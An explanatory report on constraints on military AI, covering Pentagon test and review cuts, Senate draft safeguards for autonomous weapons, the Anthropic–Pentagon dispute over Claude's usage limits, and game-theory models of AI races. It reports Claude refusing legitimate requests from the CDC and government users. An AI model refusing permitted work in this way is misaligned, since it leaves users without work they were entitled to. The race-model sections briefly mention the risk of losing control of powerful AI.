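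### Fewer people to run the tests

The Pentagon's independent test office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. For autonomous weapons, it sets standards for operational tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to about half its previous staff, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, saying a review had found redundant work. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

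Cutting testers speeds up a programme only if the testing requirements are cut too. Suppose an office can assess 20 weapons a year and receives 16. If it loses half its capacity and the requirements stay the same, it can assess only 10, and the backlog grows by six a year. Programme managers would then have a real delay to complain about, which might lead to a waiver. The armed services run many tests themselves and could take over some of the work, but they would be judging weapons they want to buy.

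### The Senate committee's draft safeguards

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Its draft of the annual defence authorization bill would write the existing review process into statute, according to Arms Control Today, and set criteria for testing. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow human supervision, with a way to intervene or end an attack
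- have a fail-safe that enables manual control
- give their controllers adequate data for monitoring
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee's draft includes safeguards on autonomous weapons, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposes a new command for robotic systems. The safeguards mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. That counts against the idea that attitudes to these constraints simply follow party lines.

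Some of the safeguards could significantly reduce performance. If the draft's language on supervision and manual control requires a working communications link throughout an attack, it would rule out drones designed to keep going when jamming cuts the link, which the current directive doesn't rule out. The penalty would be small if the language requires only that an operator can take over when there is a link. The draft also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS notes that it doesn't spell out what that judgment would involve.

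Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that aren't set by law, so writing the senior review into statute would protect it from the board. A statute would also prevent a later defense secretary from canceling the review with a memo, which is how the Pentagon canceled its deadline for old cluster munitions.

It is still unclear whether the safeguards will become law. The authorization act, cited as S. 4784 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending-bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has called the act "almost done", but Congress doesn't appear to have enacted a final version by early December.

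Congress is also pressing for faster procurement. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology.

### Recording every refusal

Hegseth's memo of September 28, 2026, told officials who review requests to use counter-drone equipment to treat any delay as an operational risk. A corrected version, dated November 5, requires them to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

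An official who refuses a request now creates a record that superiors can criticise. Vincent mentions no similar record for an approval that goes wrong, such as a jammer that disrupts a passing airliner. If only refusals are recorded, a cautious official has more to explain than a careless one, even when the caution was justified.

If the task force recorded how long each check took and whether a drone did any damage in the meantime, it could measure the performance penalty that people have so far only asserted. To judge whether the checks are worth keeping, it would also need to count the accidents they prevent.

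Other parts of the September memo reduce delay without removing a check. Vincent reports that the task force is to keep a shared library of hazard assessments and approved precautions, so that a second base buying the same jammer needn't start again. Hegseth also wants already-tested software to get security approval in days or weeks instead of months.

Legal review also remains. Under the November correction, completed reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, where the earlier version named a deputy general counsel. The correction also deletes a sentence about that deputy helping to coordinate a fielding review. Vincent got no explanation from the Pentagon, and the deletion alone doesn't show that officials dropped the fielding review. Many counter-drone systems wouldn't need the senior review under Directive 3000.09 anyway, because they are jammers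 or supervised systems that defend bases.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could extend this preference for speed to many more weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's organisers want it operating by October 1, 2027 and plan to discuss special purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026. The organisers write that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The command's approved mission mentions rapid production, low cost and combat power, but not human judgment or civilian harm. Directive 3000.09 would still apply, as it does to every other command. But if the command's buyers based their scoring criteria on the mission statement alone, a safeguard would earn no points.

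### Britain's JSP 936

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is the UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook for military AI, published in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, so it would apply to targeting software like Maven, whereas Directive 3000.09 leaves out systems that aren't weapons.

JSP 936 makes a senior officer in each major part of the British defence ministry responsible for its use of AI. Project teams have to consider ethical risks early and revisit them as the system changes, and riskier projects need more senior approval. In principle, this lets a harmless office tool through quickly and helps a weapons team find problems while they are still easy to fix. The broad scope also creates paperwork for many projects that could never hurt anyone. The ministry doesn't appear to have published how long the process takes, so it isn't yet clear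 whether early review is faster.

JSP 936 is internal policy, so a British government could loosen it as easily as an American government could rewrite its directive. The legal review of new weapons would be harder to remove in Britain than in the United States, because Britain is bound by Article 36 and the United States never ratified the protocol that contains it.

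## Why did the Pentagon reject usage limits set by an AI company?

A government can rewrite its own procurement rules if it finds them too restrictive, but it needs a supplier's agreement to change the limits in their contract. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to agree to such a change. The Pentagon shut the company out of its supply chain, and the two sides were still in court that autumn.

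### What the contract allowed

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that writes text and code and can use other software to carry out tasks. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

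Anthropic limits what Claude does in several ways. It trains Claude to avoid some behaviour, so Claude may refuse a request. On the commercial version, separate software can also detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, that software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Customers also accept a usage policy. The Pentagon's version permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

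The policy was a contractual promise with no technical enforcement. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts or block a use that broke the rules. A breach might have led to a lawsuit or the loss of a supplier, but Anthropic could not have stopped a weapon in the middle of an attack.

### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop every usage limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months. During the talks, Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for AI contracts in his January strategy.

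Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

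Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Pentagon offices got 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

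### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
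| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. It also found that officials had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had misapplied the 2010 law, which is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth's lawyers conceded that he had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

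In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as covering even a supplier with good motives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception, and that a company openly enforcing its own restrictions was not deceiving anyone.

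On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on November 20 that the court would probably agree, but it does not appear to have decided by early December. Until it decides, the 2018 label stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

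### What the Pentagon objected to

Some of the Pentagon's objections concerned performance. In 2025, Claude refused legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the D.C. Circuit also noted more than one occasion when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. However, the California court's long account of the evidence gives no figure for how often military users encounter such refusals.

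The harm from a refusal depends on what the user can do next. Suppose an intelligence office sends a model 1,000 requests a day and the model refuses 2 percent of them. If a second model can handle each refused request in a minute, the office loses 20 minutes a day. But a single refusal could be fatal for a crew that needs an answer before a missile lands.

The "all lawful uses" contract term that Hegseth demanded would not have stopped the model from refusing some lawful requests. Refusals come from how Anthropic trains the model, while the term only changes what the customer may ask.

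Michael raised a second performance problem. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. By the delay formula used earlier, a ten-minute call would lose almost every target if targets stay exposed for an average of one minute. But the call would be necessary only for a prohibited use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon did not want AI weapons that "operate without human involvement". If he meant it, such calls should have been rare. The worry was still reasonable, because armed forces plan for emergencies they hope to avoid.

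The Pentagon also feared losing access to the model. In a memo that became the basis for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns about the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

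The fear of a remote shutdown turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon tests it first. By March 24 Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version, and said real-time access was not its "true concern".

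The D.C. Circuit's majority found this narrower concern sufficient. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". They have a point, because a military that stopped taking new versions would soon be using an outdated model. But the same concern applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

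The Pentagon's remaining objection was about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and later accused Anthropic of trying to seize one. After the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

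The D.C. Circuit lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. Supporting the lawsuit doesn't necessarily mean they supported the limits, since someone could dislike both the limits and the government's response to them.

### Why Anthropic kept the limits

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mostly about performance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He added that they might one day be critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. This limit could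 therefore have ended once the models were reliable enough.

Amodei had told Michael that the company based this judgment on its own training and testing, but his public statement gives no error rate. Outsiders can't tell how many wrongful strikes the limit would have prevented or how much performance the Pentagon would have lost.

Hegseth halved the Pentagon's independent test office, and officials can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. Both facts weaken an argument that a Pentagon official could make, that the supplier's limit is unnecessary because an unreliable weapon should fail the government's own tests.

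Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was moral and legal, and better models would only strengthen it. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Parnell answered that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon had no interest in it. The two men evidently meant different things by "mass surveillance", because Amodei worried about practices that are legal. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's interpretation would normally have determined what the Pentagon could do.

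Anthropic also had its own interest in keeping the limits. It told the court that dropping them would erode the purpose its founders created it to serve. A reputation for safety also helps the company attract staff and customers. Keeping the limits was still a large financial risk, since Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### What Google and OpenAI accepted

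On May 1 the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to provide their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes these agreements and summarises press reports that Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly also contains restrictive wording.

| | Anthropic's terms | Google's reported terms |
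|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | Prohibited | The AI should not be used for it |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | The AI should not be used in them without appropriate human supervision and control |
| Disputed cases | By Michael's account, Anthropic would have to approve exceptions | Google cannot veto lawful government decisions |

The Pentagon was evidently willing to sign a contract with Google that mentioned both of the subjects it had fought Anthropic over, and this contract gave it the final say. This supports the explanation based on authority, though the two companies' weapons clauses are too different for a direct comparison. The "appropriate" supervision in Google's clause echoes the flexible standard in Directive 3000.09, so a weapon that satisfied the directive might satisfy Google's contract and still violate Anthropic's. Google's clause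 therefore gave the Pentagon more freedom to use autonomous weapons as well as the right to interpret the rule.

The surveillance clauses make a better comparison because they cover almost the same conduct. They differ mainly in that Google's wording is softer and Google can't insist on its own interpretation. The contract is classified and its wording comes from press reports, so a sentence missing from those reports could change the comparison.

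OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on February 27, hours after the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, who had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The California court's order doesn't explain what the layer does. If it restricts the model, the Pentagon accepted a technical constraint from OpenAI on the same day it rejected contractual ones from Anthropic.

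### Performance or authority?

The best argument that perceived penalties drove the decision is that usage limits create uncertainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool. It isn't obvious where "lethal autonomous warfare" begins. If Claude ranked targets for a drone swarm that would attack without further approval, an officer might need a lawyer's opinion on the contract as well as on the law of war, and could lose the target while waiting, even if Anthropic never objected. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted a similar reason for excluding Claude entirely, writing that Hegseth wanted to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use.

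This argument can also explain the timing. The limits may have mattered little while Claude mostly helped analysts, but they would matter more once Hegseth's strategy called for AI agents that could help carry out the kill chain.

The argument that the Pentagon was protecting its authority rests on what it did when it could have reduced the supposed performance penalty. A buyer worried only about performance could have kept Claude for intelligence analysis and used another company's model for the two prohibited purposes, but the Pentagon gave up Claude for everything. Hegseth's ultimatum also offered to settle the matter if Anthropic signed, although a signature would not have prevented refusals or tampering with a later version. When the fear of a remote shutdown collapsed in March, the Pentagon changed its reasons but kept the exclusion, which Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3.

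That last piece of evidence is the most useful for testing the hypothesis, which predicts that correcting a mistaken belief about a penalty makes a buyer more willing to accept the constraint. The Pentagon abandoned its most alarming claim but did not change its position. The test is imperfect because officials in the middle of a lawsuit have reasons not to back down, and they could still point to the risk from future versions.

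On balance, concern about authority explains the Pentagon's rejection of the limits better than their perceived performance penalty does. Fear of losing access probably added to the resistance, and Michael may have sincerely had this fear in early March. Neither explanation accounts for the full punishment. Banning Claude from civilian agencies could not make a weapon faster or more reliable, and Scientific American reports that a senior official had told Axios beforehand that Anthropic would "pay a price". Anger at a public critic, which the California court considered the main motive, fits those measures better.

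The Pentagon's response to the Senate's draft safeguards for autonomous weapons could show more clearly why it rejected Anthropic's limits. If the safeguards become law and the Pentagon accepts them without a similar fight, that would suggest it objected mainly to a company setting the limits. If it resists them because they would slow its weapons down, that would be stronger evidence for the performance explanation than the dispute with Anthropic provides.

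## Does military competition make constraints too costly to keep?

Officials who want fewer constraints on military AI often point to rivals, and their argument can persuade even people who value the constraints. A general may believe that a person should approve every strike, yet conclude that an army with this rule will lose if its enemy drops the rule and wins battles as a result. The winner would then decide how such weapons behave, so the constraint would not have protected anyone for long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which examines this reasoning, traces it to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who argued that a much stronger side doesn't need to fight and a weaker one would be foolish to try. On this view, a country that slows down for safety checks becomes less safe.

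### A game with two armies

A simple game shows when competition would lead armies to drop a constraint. Two armies each choose whether to keep it or drop it. An army that drops it while its rival keeps it gains an advantage *g*, and the rival loses *g*. Any army that drops it also loses *h* through accidents, civilian deaths and reduced support from allies. If both drop it, their advantages cancel out and each ends up with −*h*. The table gives one army's result when *h* is 3.

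| This army | Its rival | Result if *g* = 5 | Result if *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 0 | 0 |
| Drops | Keeps | 2 | −1 |
| Keeps | Drops | −5 | −2 |
| Drops | Drops | −3 | −3 |

When *g* is 5, each army does better by dropping the constraint, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and end up with −3, although they could have had 0 by both keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When *g* is 2, each army does better by keeping the constraint, whatever its rival does, so both keep it without a treaty.

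Now suppose the true edge *g* is 2 but both armies believe it is 5. Both drop the constraint and get −3. Experience won't correct their belief, because they get −3 whether *g* is 2 or 5, and each can attribute its missing advantage to the other side dropping the constraint too. Rivals can therefore keep believing in an exaggerated performance penalty.

Armies can also underestimate *h*. ARI warns that enemies will feed false data to AI systems and deceive their sensors, which would make an unsupervised weapon more dangerous to its owner than peacetime tests suggest.

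In this game, the rival's choice makes no difference to what an army should do. An army does better by dropping the constraint if and only if *g* is greater than *h*. The argument "They have dropped it, so we must" requires a further assumption, that falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose an army gains 2 by dropping the constraint alone but loses 5 if its rival does so alone, and *h* is still 3. Each army now does best by copying the other. If an army thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival will drop the constraint, keeping and dropping both give an average result of −1.67. It should keep the constraint if it thinks the chance is lower than that, and drop it if it thinks the chance is higher.

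Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits the competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents a decision about autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt", in which each side cooperates if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites two works that call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" of the same kind, because racing increases the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology.

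*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone for safety becomes less secure. The formula omits accidents, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. Omitting them sets *h* to zero, which guarantees that dropping constraints is advantageous. That is a poor assumption for a weapon that could hit its own side in its first week of use.

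### When knowing more about a rival adds danger

Formal race models let each side choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

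A large *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. When *µ* is 2, the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as abandoning every precaution. The probabilities of disaster below are calculated from the published formulas, with enmity at its maximum of 1.

| Teams | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
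| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the danger here because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. When every team knows every team's capability and enmity is 1, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead. A lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more allows full safety. Lower enmity can reverse the comparison between the two right-hand columns, but knowing its own capability never makes a team safer.

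In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, which is higher when luck matters less. A state that gives up 0.2 more safety than an equally capable rival wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 percent when *m* is 10. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety raises the chance of winning by more. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races (above an *m* of about 6 in the paper's main example). In less decisive races it is safer, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

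Dropping constraints on drones seems unlikely to decide a war, though a few more hits per hundred sorties can matter a great deal to a brigade. If so, militaries should feel less pressure to drop constraints than talk of an arms race implies. Missile defence and nuclear command may be exceptions, because a single failure there could decide the outcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a case of a false belief about a rival. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up it had helped to start. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and by then the programme had factories,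 contracts and other justifications.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which would make such mistakes harder to correct. However, the information in these models is about a rival's capabilities, not its safeguards. Learning that an enemy's drones are nearly as good as one's own might increase the temptation to cut corners, but if the rivalry is a trust dilemma, learning that the enemy still requires human approval should reduce it.

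### When cheaper safety adds danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows why armies may not behave more safely when safety takes less away from performance. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period they can wait, use a weaker version that they understand well, or use the most powerful version they can build. Winning has a payoff of 0, losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1.

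In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each attempt safer but the race as a whole more dangerous, because both states would stop waiting, an effect economists call risk compensation.

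Making a weapon more accurate could lead to more wrongful strikes if an army then uses it more often. Suppose an army thinks an autonomous drone hits the wrong target on 5 percent of sorties, so it allows only 100 sorties a month and expects about five wrongful strikes. Better software cuts the rate to 2 percent, and the army, now reassured, allows 400 sorties, which would lead to about eight wrongful strikes. This would still be an improvement if human crews would otherwise have flown the extra 300 sorties and made more mistakes, so the total alone doesn't show whether the software helped.

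Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy them too early. A half-working ethical governor could have that effect. When enmity is high, though, states may already be using their most dangerous technology, so making it safer simply reduces the risk.

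Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because developers trade the added safety for performance. In the model, total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

The state that is behind can be more dangerous than the leader. It gives up if it has no realistic chance, and it can wait for a safer version if it has nearly caught up, but a bitter rival between those positions may gamble on using a weapon that works but is poorly understood. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results also hold when a disaster mostly harms the state that causes it. None of the models covers the most common harm from a bad strike, which falls on civilians who belong to neither competitor. A government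 that cares little about those civilians has a smaller *h*, so it will drop a constraint for a smaller advantage.

### What people do in a laboratory race

Models assume that players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed 338 people racing in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player by one step, while an unsafe move advanced them by one and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. But unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

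The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest statistical model, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was less consistent across the models.

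The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment should test them. The players were not officers, and no lives depended on their choices. Still, the results resemble a trust dilemma more than a prisoner's dilemma, because people copied their opponents. If defence officials behave similarly, their beliefs about a rival's safeguards could matter more than their knowledge of the danger of their own weapons.

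### Is it an arms race?

Critics of the phrase "arms race" doubt that any of these games describes military AI. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), pointed out that countries were spending only a small share of their defence budgets on AI, whereas an arms race normally means rapid and competitive growth in weapons. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. An army can use it to schedule repairs or translate documents, and there is no point at which one side wins.

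*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews other comparisons, including one with the space race, which was partly a contest for prestige. If prestige drives a programme, its supporters may want an autonomous weapon even when it gives no advantage in battle.

The criticism matters for constraints because much of the rivalry is over things like chips, factories and trained staff, which a constraint hardly affects. In Ukraine, onboard guidance greatly improved hit rates under jamming while people still chose the targets. Dropping human approval would address few of the many reasons an army can fall behind in military AI.

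Scharre worried that fear of falling behind would lead armies to shorten testing and field unsafe systems. Even without an arms race in the strict sense, this can happen if just one official believes the rival is moving faster.

### What is known about China and Russia

American officials have long suggested that rivals will give machines more freedom. In 2015 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, hypothesized that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and would therefore tend towards full automation. Four years later Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. In 2026 Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI.

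The evidence behind these statements is thin. Work was guessing, and a sales brochure does not show how the Chinese army would use a drone. Coffman described a weapon that fires when its AI sensor detects movement, but he named no actual system. Landmines also attack without an operator, and American policy permits them.

Chinese military writing contains support for both views. Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds, which suggests that people would have to give up some control. But in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that commanders could not trust. American officers express much the same worries.

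The Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, which also weakens Work's hypothesis. A leader who distrusts subordinates might replace them with machines, but might equally distrust a machine that acts without orders.

China's diplomatic position is weak evidence of restraint. In 2018 it said at UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It later described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, runs without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a drone with an off switch is acceptable. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody can compare its statements with its conduct in battle.

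In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and choose targets with an onboard computer. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russia as reckless, but it also has the drone's wreckage to examine. Russia's drones face heavy jamming, as Ukraine's do, so both countries have the same practical reason for onboard autonomy. The V2U therefore doesn't by itself show that Russia is indifferent to human control.

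Human operators flew the drones in Russia's worst documented drone attacks on civilians. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian operators had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson with short-range drones that sent them live video. Human approval does not protect civilians if the operator wants to kill them. Russia's disregard for the laws of war therefore does not prove that it has gained an edge by automating.

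The public evidence therefore makes it fairly likely that Russia will do without human approval when that is useful, but leaves China's intentions uncertain. An American planner who lumps the two together as "adversaries" will probably overestimate how far China has gone. Chinese planners face the same problem, because Hegseth's January strategy puts speed ahead of caution, and they could reasonably conclude from it that the United States is dropping its own constraints.

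### The talks in Geneva

An agreement could remove the competitive penalty by applying the same constraint to both sides. In the game with *g* at 5, two armies that both keep the constraint get 0 instead of −3. Where *g* is smaller than *h*, the armies need accurate beliefs but no agreement.

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its review conference in November 2026 considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

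The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how treaty supporters made successive concessions. They first changed "protocol" to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". On November 21, Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and reportedly to "prohibitions and restrictions". The final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It remains open whether that instrument will be binding, and Russia or the United States can veto it later.

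Løvold concludes that states serious about regulation will have to negotiate elsewhere. They could do so through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or on their own, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. This would produce a stronger text sooner. But a treaty without Russia, China and the United States would not impose the same performance penalty on the armies that most fear one another, and members have left the mine treaty when they felt threatened by a neighbour that never joined.

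Even a universal rule would affect some armies more than others. A requirement for human approval hampers an army more if it is short of pilots or if its enemy is better at jamming. A state that expects a rule to weaken it more than its rival has reason to refuse, even if the rule applies equally to both.

### Promises without a treaty

Voluntary declarations are easier to sign than binding agreements. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three declarations, none of them legally binding.

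| Summit | Support for the declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

Support fell as the texts became more specific and relations between the major powers worsened, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The pattern is not evidence that the declarations reassured anyone enough to accept stricter ones.

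Washington and Beijing have made more progress with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, on November 20, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a broader understanding. The Geneva conference ended the next day with the United States resisting binding rules.

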